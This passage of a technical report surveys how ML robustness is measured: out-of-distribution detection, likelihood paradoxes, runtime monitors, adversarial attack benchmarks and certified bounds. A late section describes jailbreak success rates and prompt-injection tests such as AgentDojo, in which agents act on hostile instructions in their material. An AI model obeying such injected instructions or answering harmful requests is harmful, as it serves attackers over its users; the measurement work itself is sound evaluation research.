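Rankings also change with the classifier. On a base-sized SwinV2, the plain Mahalanobis detector had a mean FPR95 of 41.6%, slightly worse than nearest neighbour's 40.0%. Averaged over all 44 classifiers, Mahalanobis++ did best at 34.9%, which means that when set to accept 95% of ordinary images, it would also accept about a third of unfamiliar ones. This average gives SSB-hard the same weight as iNaturalist, so an engineer who expects mostly one kind of unfamiliar input will learn more from the column for the most similar dataset.

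### Surprise adequacy

Executing every branch of a program, as traditional software testers try to do, is little use for testing a neural network because the network's behaviour depends on learned weights. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed choosing test inputs by how much the activations they produce differ from those produced by the training data. They wanted test sets to range from familiar inputs to quite surprising ones, but to exclude irrelevant ones, such as a traffic sign for a classifier of animals.

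"Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy" defines a distance-based score for how surprising a new input is to a classifier. The distance from the new input to the nearest training input with the same predicted class is dist_a. The distance from that training input to the nearest one in any other class is dist_b. The score is dist_a / dist_b. If the distances are 2 and 4, the score is 0.5, and an input 6 away from the same neighbour would score 1.5. The ratio needs class boundaries, so the paper does not use it for networks that predict a steering angle.

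The likelihood-based score works for those too. It places a small Gaussian bump at the activations of each training input, averages the bumps into a density, and takes the negative logarithm of the density at the new input's activations.

Surprise coverage applies either score to a whole test set. The tester picks an upper limit, divides the range below it into equal buckets, and counts the share of buckets that contain at least one test input. With the likelihood-based score, the standard MNIST test images covered 29.5% of 1,000 buckets. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples from five attacks raised coverage to 62.0%. These percentages depend on the upper limit, which the team set by hand to between 5 and 2,000, depending on the network.

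On MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell as the team added more surprising images to a test set, so the scores do carry some information about how hard an image is to classify. But they depend heavily on which layer supplies the activations. On MNIST, the likelihood-based score separated one attack's adversarial examples from ordinary images with an AUROC of 99.61% at one layer but 37.96% at the last hidden layer, where the adversarial examples were generally less surprising than the ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, a single layer gave 99.77% for one version of an attack and 51.86% for another, and a tester choosing a layer can't know in advance which attack to expect.

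Kim and colleagues also used surprise to select images for retraining, and in their abstract they claim relative accuracy gains of up to 77.5%. In the case they give for that figure, accuracy on adversarial examples was 15.60% after retraining with images from the least surprising quarter of the range and 28.69% with images from the full range, so the network still misclassified most adversarial examples.

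Computing the scores for a whole test set requires a quadratic number of distance calculations. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) cut the evaluation time by up to 97% with a faster program and reproduced part of the original results on MNIST. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022) reports that the camera maker Axis Communications compared surprise adequacy with other metrics and chose a different one, partly because surprise adequacy did not scale to its data.

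### Why a likely input can still be an outsider

A generative model offers what looks like a more direct answer. It learns a probability density p(x) over inputs, so an input with low density should be unlike the training data. A normalizing flow, one type of generative model, computes the density exactly. It turns the image x into a list of numbers z of the same length by a reversible function, and uses

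log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|,

where p(z) is usually a standard Gaussian and the second term corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes space around x.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles, then tested it on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the model gave the house numbers a log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher on average, although the training set contained nothing like them.

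The same thing happened with a model trained on FashionMNIST clothing (2.958) and tested on MNIST digits (1.833), with one trained on CelebA faces and tested on SVHN, and with one trained on ImageNet and tested on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Two other types of generative model also assigned higher likelihood to the outside data, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. The effect is not symmetric, since a Glow model trained on SVHN does not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. As a detector, the likelihood can be far worse than guessing. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) cites AUROCs below 10% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

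Nalisnick and colleagues traced the result to simple statistics. The two datasets have roughly the same average pixel values, but SVHN's vary less, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Moving an image's pixels towards grey raised its likelihood, and images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Their mathematical argument uses a local approximation and covers only flows whose stretching term is the same for every input, though the effect is not limited to those flows.

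A better-trained model need not fix the problem. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) attributes it to entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For training data P, outside data Q and a model p, the average log-likelihood of P minus that of Q equals

KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P),

where H is entropy and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits each distribution. Suppose P is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, Q is one with the same mean and standard deviation 0.1, and the model fits P perfectly. Then KL(P‖p) is 0, KL(Q‖p) is 1.808 and the entropy difference is −2.303. The total is −0.495, so the outside data get the higher likelihood even though the model has made no error.

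In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain why a model never generates the outside images to which it assigns high likelihoods. Probability is density multiplied by volume, and a very thin region can have a high density but almost no volume. In their three-dimensional example, the training data spread out in two directions and the outside data in only one. If the spread is 1 along those directions and 0.001 in the others, and the outside region has 1% of the total probability, its peak density is still about ten times that of the main region. Only simpler data trigger the effect because they spread out in fewer directions. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an input only if its likelihood is high and the model's density around it extends in enough directions.

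Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that the density of a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions is highest at the centre, but nearly every sample lies about 55 units away from it. They therefore flag an input if its likelihood is either too low or too high to be typical of the training data. This test detected the out-of-distribution data in several of the difficult cases, but not all.

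Other researchers blame the models. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, argue that a single Gaussian for p(z) doesn't suit data with several clusters. Using a mixture instead, they lowered the likelihoods of outside inputs on two pairs of datasets. Kamkari and colleagues cite evidence that flows respond mainly to local correlations between pixels, which photographs of very different things share. These accounts are compatible with the entropy argument. That argument shows that the reversal can happen, and the pixel correlations help explain why it happens with these images. *Resultant* (2024) still calls the fundamental reasons unresolved.

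*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) explains that, in theory, the best criterion for detecting an input from outside the training distribution is the ratio of its likelihood under the training distribution to its likelihood under the outside distribution. The outside distribution is unknown, so the paper uses the language model from before fine-tuning in its place.

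Kim and Yoon instead add random noise to each image before computing its likelihood, and add more if its embedding is unlike those of the training images. This restored the expected order on ten pairs of datasets. It worked about equally well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. In that version, all the information about the image must have come from the embedding similarity, which sets the amount of noise. The experiment therefore supports using distances between embeddings more than it supports using likelihoods.

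### Distances between whole datasets

An engineer may also want to know whether a month of images from a new city differs as a whole from the training set. Three distances are common, usually computed on embeddings:

- The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to rearrange one dataset into the other, as with the piles of sand earlier, but with whole inputs instead of pixels.
- The Fréchet distance fits a Gaussian to each dataset and compares the two. With one feature, its square is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².
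- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a function k that scores how alike two inputs are. Its square is the average of k within the first dataset, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them.

Two different datasets can have a Fréchet distance of 0. For example, one dataset might contain four values of −1 and four of 1, and another might contain one −2, six 0s and one 2. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so their Fréchet distance is 0. Their Wasserstein distance is 1, because every value has to move by 1 to turn one dataset into the other. Their squared MMD is about 0.15 with the kernel k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2).

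Researchers use the Fréchet distance mainly to judge how closely generated images match real ones, and MMD to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. Neither use requires predicting a classifier's accuracy, and the evidence that these measures can do so is mixed. Deng and Zheng reported in 2021 that accuracy fell steadily as the Fréchet distance increased across many test sets that they had made by transforming images. In the same year, Guillory and colleagues found that neither measure gave reliable estimates of accuracy across a wider variety of shifts, and that the change in the classifier's average confidence worked better.

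The two results are compatible if the distance mostly measures how strong a given kind of change is, and different kinds of change do different amounts of harm. The linear classifier with weights (5, 0) from the start of the report is an extreme case. Adding 10 to the second coordinate of every input moves the dataset a long way but changes no predictions, while subtracting 0.3 from the first coordinate moves it very little but flips the prediction for every input with a score of 1. An engineer can use a dataset distance to decide when to collect labelled examples, but needs the labels to measure how much accuracy the model has lost.

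### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

A runtime monitor watches a model in operation and triggers a safe response, such as braking or handing over to a person, when it classifies the model's output as unreliable. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) argue that detecting OOD inputs is the wrong goal for such a monitor, because some unusual inputs are harmless and some ordinary ones cause errors. They recommend evaluating a monitor by how many of the model's wrong predictions it catches.

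Suppose a camera system processes 1,000 images. It gets 90% of 900 ordinary images right and 60% of 100 unusual ones, making 90 + 40 = 130 errors. A perfect OOD detector, with an AUROC of 100%, would flag all 100 unusual images and no others. It would catch 40 of the 130 errors, miss the other 90, and discard 60 correct answers.

The usual threshold, which accepts 95% of ordinary images, is also unsuitable for many monitors. If one image in 1,000 is unusual, the detector raises about 50 false alarms for each unusual image. Even with an FPR95 of 21%, only about one alarm in 64 would be for an unusual image. At ten images a second, a false alarm would occur every two seconds on average.

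OOD scores are most useful for objects outside the model's list of classes, because any class the model predicts for them is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues mention a dog crossing the road in front of a system that has no class for dogs. When the score triggers an alarm for such an object, the system can't rely on getting a better prediction from the same model. If the cause is a faulty camera instead, a backup sensor may solve the problem.

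Researchers have not yet settled where to attach the monitor. A monitor that examines only the input is independent of the model, so a separate team can build it, but it has little information about where that model fails. It suits a model that is reliable throughout clearly defined operating conditions. A monitor on the internal layers has more information about the model, but Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed way to choose the layer, which is also a problem for surprise adequacy. Monitors based on output confidence need little computation and flag unfamiliar inputs well, but they seem to be worse at finding the model's errors. The survey also cites a comparison in which several published methods performed poorly despite good results in their original papers.

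A wrong prediction isn't always dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues describe work on a self-driving car in which the obstacle detector's mistakes threatened safety only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. A monitor for that car could use a stricter threshold for unusual images in those situations and a looser one elsewhere.

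## Robustness measured by attack

Once evaluators have chosen a similarity measure and a budget, they can test a model by searching for an input within the budget that the model gets wrong. An attack is a program that carries out this search. Evaluators use attacks to measure robustness, so a poor attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

### Scores from a list of distances

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, both label five photographs correctly. For each photograph, the table gives the smallest L∞ perturbation, in colour steps, that makes each model misclassify it. The customary limit is 8 steps.

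| Photograph | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 14 |
| 4 | 11 | 15 |
| 5 | 10 | 24 |

Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of photographs with a distance greater than ε. At 8 steps, robust accuracy is 100% for A and 60% for B.

The attack success rate looks at the same test from the attacker's side. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, define it as the share of test inputs for which the attack produces an altered input x′ with

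f(x′) ≠ y and ||x′ − x||ₚ ≤ ε,

where y is the true label. An attack that never missed an error would have a success rate of 0% on A and 40% on B at 8 steps.

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, call the minimum distance the pointwise robustness, ρ(f, x), and derive two statistics from it:

- Adversarial frequency is the probability that ρ(f, x) ≤ ε for an input x drawn from the data.
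- Adversarial severity is the average of ρ(f, x) over only those inputs for which ρ(f, x) ≤ ε.

At 8 steps, B has a frequency of 40% and a severity of (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5 steps. A smaller severity is worse, because the errors lie closer to the original images. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important and use severity to distinguish models with similar frequencies. Frequency is close to 1 minus robust accuracy, but it compares the model's answers with its answer on the original image, so a photograph that the model mislabels in the same way throughout the ball counts as robust.

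Severity can get worse when a model improves. If B's developers raised the distance for photograph 2 from 5 steps to 9, the frequency would fall to 20%, but the severity would worsen from 3.5 steps to 2. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) avoids this by averaging the distance over all inputs, whatever the budget. B's severity is then 12 steps instead of 3.5, so a severity figure is hard to interpret without its definition.

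### Why a failed search proves little

Nobody can compute the exact minimum distances for a large neural network, so evaluators estimate them with attacks. An attack repeatedly changes a test image, runs the model on the result, and uses the output to choose the next change, until it reaches a limit on computation. Cinà and colleagues distinguish fixed-budget attacks, which stay within ε and report whether they found an error, from minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. One run of a minimum-norm attack therefore gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget.

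A successful attack proves that the model makes an error at the measured distance, because anyone can run the model on the altered image and measure the perturbation. When an attack fails, either no error exists within the budget or the search missed it. The distance an attack finds is therefore never smaller than the true minimum, and the measured robust accuracy is never lower than the true value for the tested images. Running several attacks and keeping the best result for each image can only bring both estimates closer to the true values.

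A model's measured robustness depends on the choice of attack. In an example on Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* page, a copy of the benchmark's documentation, a model was tested on 50 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 58% under a simple attack, 54% under a stronger one, and 52% when another attack was added.

The example also shows why a success rate needs a stated denominator. The model labelled 46 of the 50 images correctly before any attack, and the two stronger attacks together made it err on 20 of those 46, a success rate of 43%. If the four original mistakes also count as successes, the rate is 24 out of 50, or 48%.

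Testing only 50 images adds sampling error. The same model has a robust accuracy of 59.53% on the leaderboard, and the standard error for a sample of 50 is about 7 points. The 52% is an upper limit for those 50 images but only an estimate for other images.

Bastani and colleagues showed how the choice of search can distort a comparison between models. They measured the adversarial frequency of LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, at a budget of 20 steps, using an older search and a new one of their own. They then trained the network further on the adversarial examples each search had found.

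| Network | Frequency, older search | Frequency, new search |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% |
| Trained further on the older search's examples | 0.99% | 6.97% |
| Trained further on the new search's examples | 1.12% | 5.03% |

Under the older search, the second network was vulnerable on a quarter fewer images than the original, but the new search showed almost no improvement. The team concluded that the network had overfitted to the examples from one search. The third network did better under both searches, though its severity under the new one worsened from 12.4 to 11.7 steps, as in the invented example.

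A third, quicker attack found an adversarial example for one of the 10,000 test images. The original network's frequency was therefore 0.01%, 1.32% or 7.15%, depending on the search. Even the highest figure may be too low, because the new search covered only a limited region around each image and tried only one wrong label.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Until 2020, researchers who proposed a defence mostly chose the attacks and settings used to test it, and they usually wanted it to do well. Croce and Hein released AutoAttack that year to remove that choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Three of the attacks use the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input affect the output, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs.

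*AUTO-ART*, a review of the field (Talluri, 2026), reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published defences. Robust accuracy was lower than in earlier tests in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard on AutoAttack. It accepts a defence only if the model

- generally has non-zero gradients with respect to its inputs,
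- gives the same output every time for the same input, and
- doesn't run an optimisation loop while making a prediction.

Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The rules therefore exclude many models for which AutoAttack would be misleading, but they also mean that leaderboard scores are not comparable with AutoAttack scores for excluded defences, such as randomised ones.

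The leaderboard also lists the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any accepted evaluation. The organisers invite outsiders to submit attacks adapted to a particular model. They want to stop developers from tuning defences to AutoAttack, which would repeat the problem that Bastani and colleagues found with LeNet.

An early copy of the RobustBench site, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, has entries up to November 2020. The best CIFAR-10 model then had 65.87% robust accuracy against L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. An ordinary network had 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% under attack. Four published defences had robust accuracy below 2%.

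On 2 April 2026, the model by Bartoldson and colleagues led the RobustBench leaderboard for the same test, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a paper from June 2026, still ranks it first. The best score has risen by about 8 points in more than five years. Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the test, since Bartoldson and colleagues judged about 7% of the attacked images invalid.

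The second-place model shows why the extra column matters. Its developers added an operation called MeanSparse to Bartoldson's network, and the modified network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, apparently more than 1.5 points better than the original. A further attack reduced its score to 73.10%, slightly below the original's. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) still calls it the most robust model, based on the AutoAttack figure.

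Small departures from the standard test can change scores by about as much as the gap between top models. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images and left out one of the four attacks. Its scores were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's, while only 0.61 points separate the top two models.

AutoAttack's figures are only upper limits on robustness. Talluri cites an attack by Guo and colleagues that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

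Robust accuracy also combines errors caused by the attack with errors the model makes anyway. The top model, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%, gets 26.29% of images wrong under attack, but it had already mislabelled 6.32% before any attack. Robust accuracy alone doesn't show how much a defence reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel argues that papers should also report how accurate an undefended model would be. Across 96 of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models for L∞, accuracy on unaltered images was on average 7.59 points below that of an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. For the 41 models with an exact match, the gap was 7.92 points.

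### AttackBench and the quality of attacks

If a robustness score depends on the attack used to measure it, the attack needs testing too. AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, compared 102 attacks on nine neural networks and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It gave every attack the same query limit, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as a query. It kept the smallest successful perturbation each attack found during its run, whereas many software libraries return the last one.

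The comparison uses robustness curves, which plot robust accuracy against the budget. For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest distance that any of the attacks found. The curve drawn from these distances is the attack frontier, the tightest estimate the whole pool can give. An attack's optimality measures how close its own curve comes to the frontier. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, give the formula as

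optimality = (c × ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (c × ε₀ − area under the frontier),

where c is the accuracy without an attack, ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and the areas run from 0 to ε₀. An attack that never succeeded would leave an area of c × ε₀ and score 0. One that matched the frontier would score 1, usually written as 100%.

Suppose c is 90%, ε₀ is 20 steps, and the area under the frontier is 8. Then c × ε₀ is 18, and an attack with an area of 9 scores (18 − 9)/(18 − 8) = 0.9. AttackBench averages these scores over all the networks, so an attack that works on only one design ranks low.

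Two implementations of the same attack can give very different results. APGD, which is also part of AutoAttack, had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the software library AdvLib but 26% in another library, ART. In the invented case above, those scores correspond to areas of 8.9 and 15.4, so the weaker implementation would make the model look about 1.7 times as robust. Cinà and colleagues found that such gaps often came from details such as the number of restarts or the quantity being maximised. Some other implementations crashed or mishandled the label numbers. Reporting only that a model was "tested with APGD" therefore omits information that could change the conclusion.

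An attack's optimality is relative to the pool of 102 attacks. If they all miss the same errors, the frontier misses them too, and an attack can score 100% while greatly overestimating robustness.

### Crossing curves

Even a perfect attack leaves the choice of budget open. These are the robust accuracies of the invented models A and B at four budgets:

| Budget in steps | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
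| 4 | 100% | 80% |
| 8 | 100% | 60% |
| 12 | 0% | 60% |
| 16 | 0% | 20% |

The curves cross at 10 steps, so a leaderboard would rank A first if it used 8 steps and B first if it used 12. Engineers who know that their sensor errors never exceed 8 steps should prefer A. If they expect larger errors, A is useless, but B still gets some images right.

The curves for the two retrained LeNets also crossed under the older search, with one network more robust at small budgets and the other at large ones.

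Scionis and colleagues examined how often defences change rank as the attack budget varies. They ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences and 10 ImageNet defences by their robustness to AutoAttack at ten budgets, using 1,000 images for each test. Under L2 attacks, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places. Under L∞ attacks, all 10 ImageNet defences moved at least two.

The number of places a model moves in the ranking can exaggerate the instability, since it doesn't reflect how far apart the models' scores are. At 8/255 in L∞, the two best CIFAR-10 defences scored 67.9% and 67.8% under the team's own set of attacks, a difference of one image in 1,000. A gap that small could easily reverse with another sample of images. Even so, a ranking at one budget is poor evidence for the ranking at another.

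### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by the whole curve. They first compute the area under it:

AUREC = ∫ ρ(ε) dε,

where ρ(ε) is now the robust accuracy at budget ε. They then build a defence frontier by taking, for each image, the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves. The Defense Optimality Index (DOI) of a model is

DOI = AUREC of the model / AUREC of the defence frontier.

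The area under the curve equals the mean distance, because each image stays correct until the budget reaches its distance. Images that were wrong from the start count as 0. The mean is 10 steps for A and 12 for B. The larger of the two distances for each of the five photographs are 9, 10, 14, 15 and 24, which average 14.4. A's DOI is therefore 10/14.4 = 69%, and B's is 12/14.4 = 83%.

B wins even though it fails on two of the five photographs at the customary budget, where A fails on none. Photograph 5's distance of 24 is enough to give B the higher mean. The DOI doesn't require anyone to pick a budget, but it gives equal weight to every budget up to the one at which the frontier reaches zero. This range can include perturbations large enough to change what the picture shows, the problem that Tramèr and colleagues raised. Scionis and colleagues advise users to consider which part of the curve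 matters for their application.

The next table gives results for four of the CIFAR-10 defences, labelled as in the paper. The robust accuracies use the usual budgets (12 in L1).

| Defence and the norm it was trained for | Robust accuracy: L1 | L2 | L∞ | DOI: L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (L∞) | 9.5% | 70.1% | 67.9% | 27.6% | 58.3% | 83.8% |
| C6 (L∞) | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% | 25.5% | 54.2% | 87.7% |
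| C8 (L1) | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% | 81.9% | 73.9% | 43.3% |
| C11 (L2) | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% | 64.1% | 82.0% | 54.5% |

C6 has the highest DOI of the 20 defences in L∞. C4 scores 1.2 points higher than C6 at a budget of 8/255, so C6 must be ahead at other budgets. In L2, C4 has a much lower DOI than C8, although its robust accuracy at the customary budget is 7.9 points higher.

The differences between norms are larger still. C6 gets two-thirds of images right under the L∞ attack and fewer than one in twelve under the L1 attack. Even a complete curve for one norm can't show this. Talluri describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When they judged each model by its worst result, the models did worse than random guessing.

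Both frontiers depend on what the team put in the pools. If a third model with a distance of 20 on every photograph joins A and B, the frontier's mean rises to 20.8 and the DOIs of A and B fall to 48% and 58%, although neither model has changed. Their order stays the same because every model's area is divided by the same number. Adding a stronger attack is more serious because it can shorten one model's distances more than another's and so reverse the order. The team has released a fixed pool of models so that new models are compared with the same frontier.

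The attacks behind these figures are good but don't always beat AutoAttack. Scionis and colleagues used 17 of the 30 models to choose a combination of attacks, then tested it on the other 13. With 12,000 queries per image and the usual L2 budgets, the combination found at least as many errors as AutoAttack on all 13 models and gave robust accuracies 1.5 points lower on average. At the usual L∞ budgets, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five models, and AutoAttack's robust accuracies were 0.2 points lower on average. The combination contains only gradient-based attacks, so it can't fairly test a model whose gradients are missing or misleading.

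The team also suggests a way to save computation. More queries can only lower a model's curve, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established model's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new model early. The new model would also rank lower in the full 12,000-query test, but that doesn't prove the established model is more robust. The established model's curve is also an upper limit, and a better attack might lower it further. Proving the order would require a lower limit for the established model, which only certification can provide.

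### Attack success rates for language models

For a language model, the attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests that the model should refuse but an attacker gets it to answer. Attackers can generally write any prompt, so there is often no norm ball or ε to limit them. The attack budget is instead the number of attempts, and evaluators have to decide which answers count as successes.

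The number of attempts allowed per request can greatly change the measured attack success rate. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. But if 5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the rate after 20 attempts is still 5%. A rate for one attempt therefore can't be converted into a rate for 20 without results for each request. A fair comparison of two models needs the same number of attempts for both, or a curve of success rate against number of attempts for each.

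The grader is often another language model, and its mistakes matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose a grader recognises 90% of real successes but also flags 5% of failed attempts as successes. If attacks succeed 10% of the time against one model and 1% of the time against another, the measured rates are 13.5% and 5.85%, so the first model appears only about twice as vulnerable as the second instead of ten times. Repeated attempts make the distortion worse. If the grader's errors are independent, a model that resists every attack would appear to fail on 64% of requests after 20 attempts each. The grading method therefore matters as much here as it did for the prompt-sensitivity scores that Hua and colleagues studied.

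Evaluators also have to agree on what they are counting. In AgentDojo, a test of AI agents that Talluri describes, GPT-4o completed 69% of its tasks under normal conditions and 45% when the material it worked with contained hostile instructions. This 24-point drop measures lost task performance rather than attack success, because an attack can disrupt a task without making the agent do what the attacker wanted. In InjecAgent, another test, GPT-4 was vulnerable 24% of the time, which is a different measure from the 24-point drop in AgentDojo.

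The choice of test cases can even reverse a ranking. Talluri reports results from a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, in which language models had to break defences for image classifiers. One system broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those taken from real research code, while another broke 54% and 21%. An evaluator could similarly misrank two chatbots by testing one on blunt requests and the other on carefully disguised ones.

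Talluri's review gives success rates of 60–80% for one method of attacking language models, using about 20 queries, and 70–85% for another. These ranges can show that the second method is stronger only if both were tested with the same models, requests, grader and number of attempts. Shared tests such as HarmBench, which covers 18 attack methods and 33 models, make it easier to hold these conditions constant. JailbreakBench uses a fixed list of 100 harmful behaviours. With so few cases, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

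A low attack success rate against a language model, like a failed search for an adversarial image, does not prove robustness. Talluri cites work by Geisler and colleagues in which changing an attack's objective raised its success rate against a defended model from 2% to 50%.

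## Certified radii, Lipschitz bounds and their estimates

Attacks give only an upper limit on a model's robustness. A lower limit, such as a certified radius, has to hold for every input in the ball, including untested ones. A very robust model can still get a small certified radius if the proof method is crude.

### Exact proof

Formal verification turns the network and the ball around an input into a set of equations and inequalities, then searches for a solution in which the label changes. If no solution exists, the model is locally robust at that input.

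Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If the verifier fixes which units output zero, the network becomes linear and the worst case is easy to find. But every unit that could go either way inside the ball can double the number of cases, so 100 such units give up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, cases. Branch-and-bound verifiers divide the cases into groups and discard a whole group when a quick calculation shows that it contains no error. This often avoids most of the computation, but *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues) notes that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. No known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

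A complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time and memory. An incomplete verifier is faster because it uses looser bounds, but it may fail to certify a robust model. For example, suppose a toy classifier has one input x and two hidden units, ReLU(1 + x) and ReLU(1 − x), and picks the label by the sign of a score equal to their sum minus 1. The score is never below 1, so no perturbation of x = 0 changes the label.

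Interval analysis, a simple incomplete method, tracks the range of each unit separately. For a budget ε of up to 1, each unit lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so the method's lower bound on the score is 1 − 2ε, and it can certify only budgets below 0.5. The bound is loose because the method ignores that one unit rises whenever the other falls. In a deep network, this looseness can build up from layer to layer.

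### Critical ε distributions

The critical ε of an input is the largest perturbation budget at which the model provably keeps the correct label. Bosman and colleagues computed it in L∞ for 12 MNIST networks, using up to 100 training and 100 test images for each network. For every image, they ran a complete verifier at budgets chosen from 200 values between 0.001 and 0.399, narrowing the range after each result. With two queries running in parallel, each image took about three and a half hours of processor time on average, even though the networks were tiny by current standards.

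The ranking of two of the networks reversed as the budget grew, as it did for the invented models A and B. At a budget of 0.012, the network called "net" kept 100% of its correctly classified training images and a larger one kept 93%. At 0.04, the figures were 49% and 66%. The networks also differed in which images were fragile. On test images, the rank correlation between two networks' critical ε values averaged only 0.39, so an image that is safe with one network may not be safe with another.

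For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a Gaussian. If the values were log-normal in general, a few dozen images would be enough to estimate how many other images have values below a given budget. But a test on at most 100 images can easily miss a moderate departure from log-normality, and the fit usually failed for MNIST networks trained on adversarial examples. Results for convolutional networks were mixed.

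On harder datasets, the verifier often ran out of time or memory. For a CIFAR-10 network, it couldn't answer any query on 30% of the test images, a share that rose to 62% after adversarial training. For one traffic-sign network, the average gap between the largest budget proven safe and the smallest at which the verifier found an error was 0.029. That is about 7/255, nearly the entire usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10, so these distributions are weak evidence of the networks' real robustness.

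In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose summarising a distribution by one of its low quantiles. An engineer chooses an acceptable share of failures, such as 5%, and the robustness margin is the largest budget that all the other inputs withstand. Model A is more robust by this measure, although model B had the larger mean distance. If one failure in five is acceptable, A's margin is about 10 colour steps and B's is about 5.

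Estimating a low quantile takes many images because few fall in the tail. In their experiments, Kielhöfer and colleagues needed at least 200 images to tell reliably which of two networks had the larger margin, or 100 if they assumed a log-normal distribution. Using fewer images helps when each one takes hours, but a poorly fitting distribution can distort estimates most in the tail. The log-normal assumption is also least reliable for adversarially trained networks, which are the main ones engineers would want to compare.

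### Lipschitz bounds

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than L × d. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on Lipschitz methods, points out that a classifier's label jumps at the decision boundary, so the constant has to describe the scores that determine the label.

Let c be the predicted class, j a rival class, and g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x) the margin between their scores. If L is a Lipschitz constant of g, then

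g(x + r) ≥ g(x) − L||r||.

The right-hand side is positive when ||r|| < g(x)/L, so class j can't score higher than class c within that distance. The certified radius is the smallest value of g(x)/L over all rival classes. If the predicted class leads its only rival by 2 and L is 4, the radius is 0.5.

For a linear classifier, this radius is exact. With weights (3, 4), the L2 Lipschitz constant is 5, so an input with a score of 1 has a certified radius of 1/5, which is its true distance to the boundary. For other models, the radius is usually too small because L is the steepest slope anywhere. The toy classifier above has slope 0 near x = 0 and slope 1 farther out, so L is 1 and the certified radius is 1, although no perturbation changes the label.

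*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) notes that computing the exact constant of a network is also NP-hard. A substitute that takes little computation is the product of the layers' constants. In the toy classifier, each of the two linear layers has a constant of √2, so the product is 2 and the radius shrinks to 0.5. If each of ten layers contributed an overestimate of 40%, the product would be about 29 times too large.

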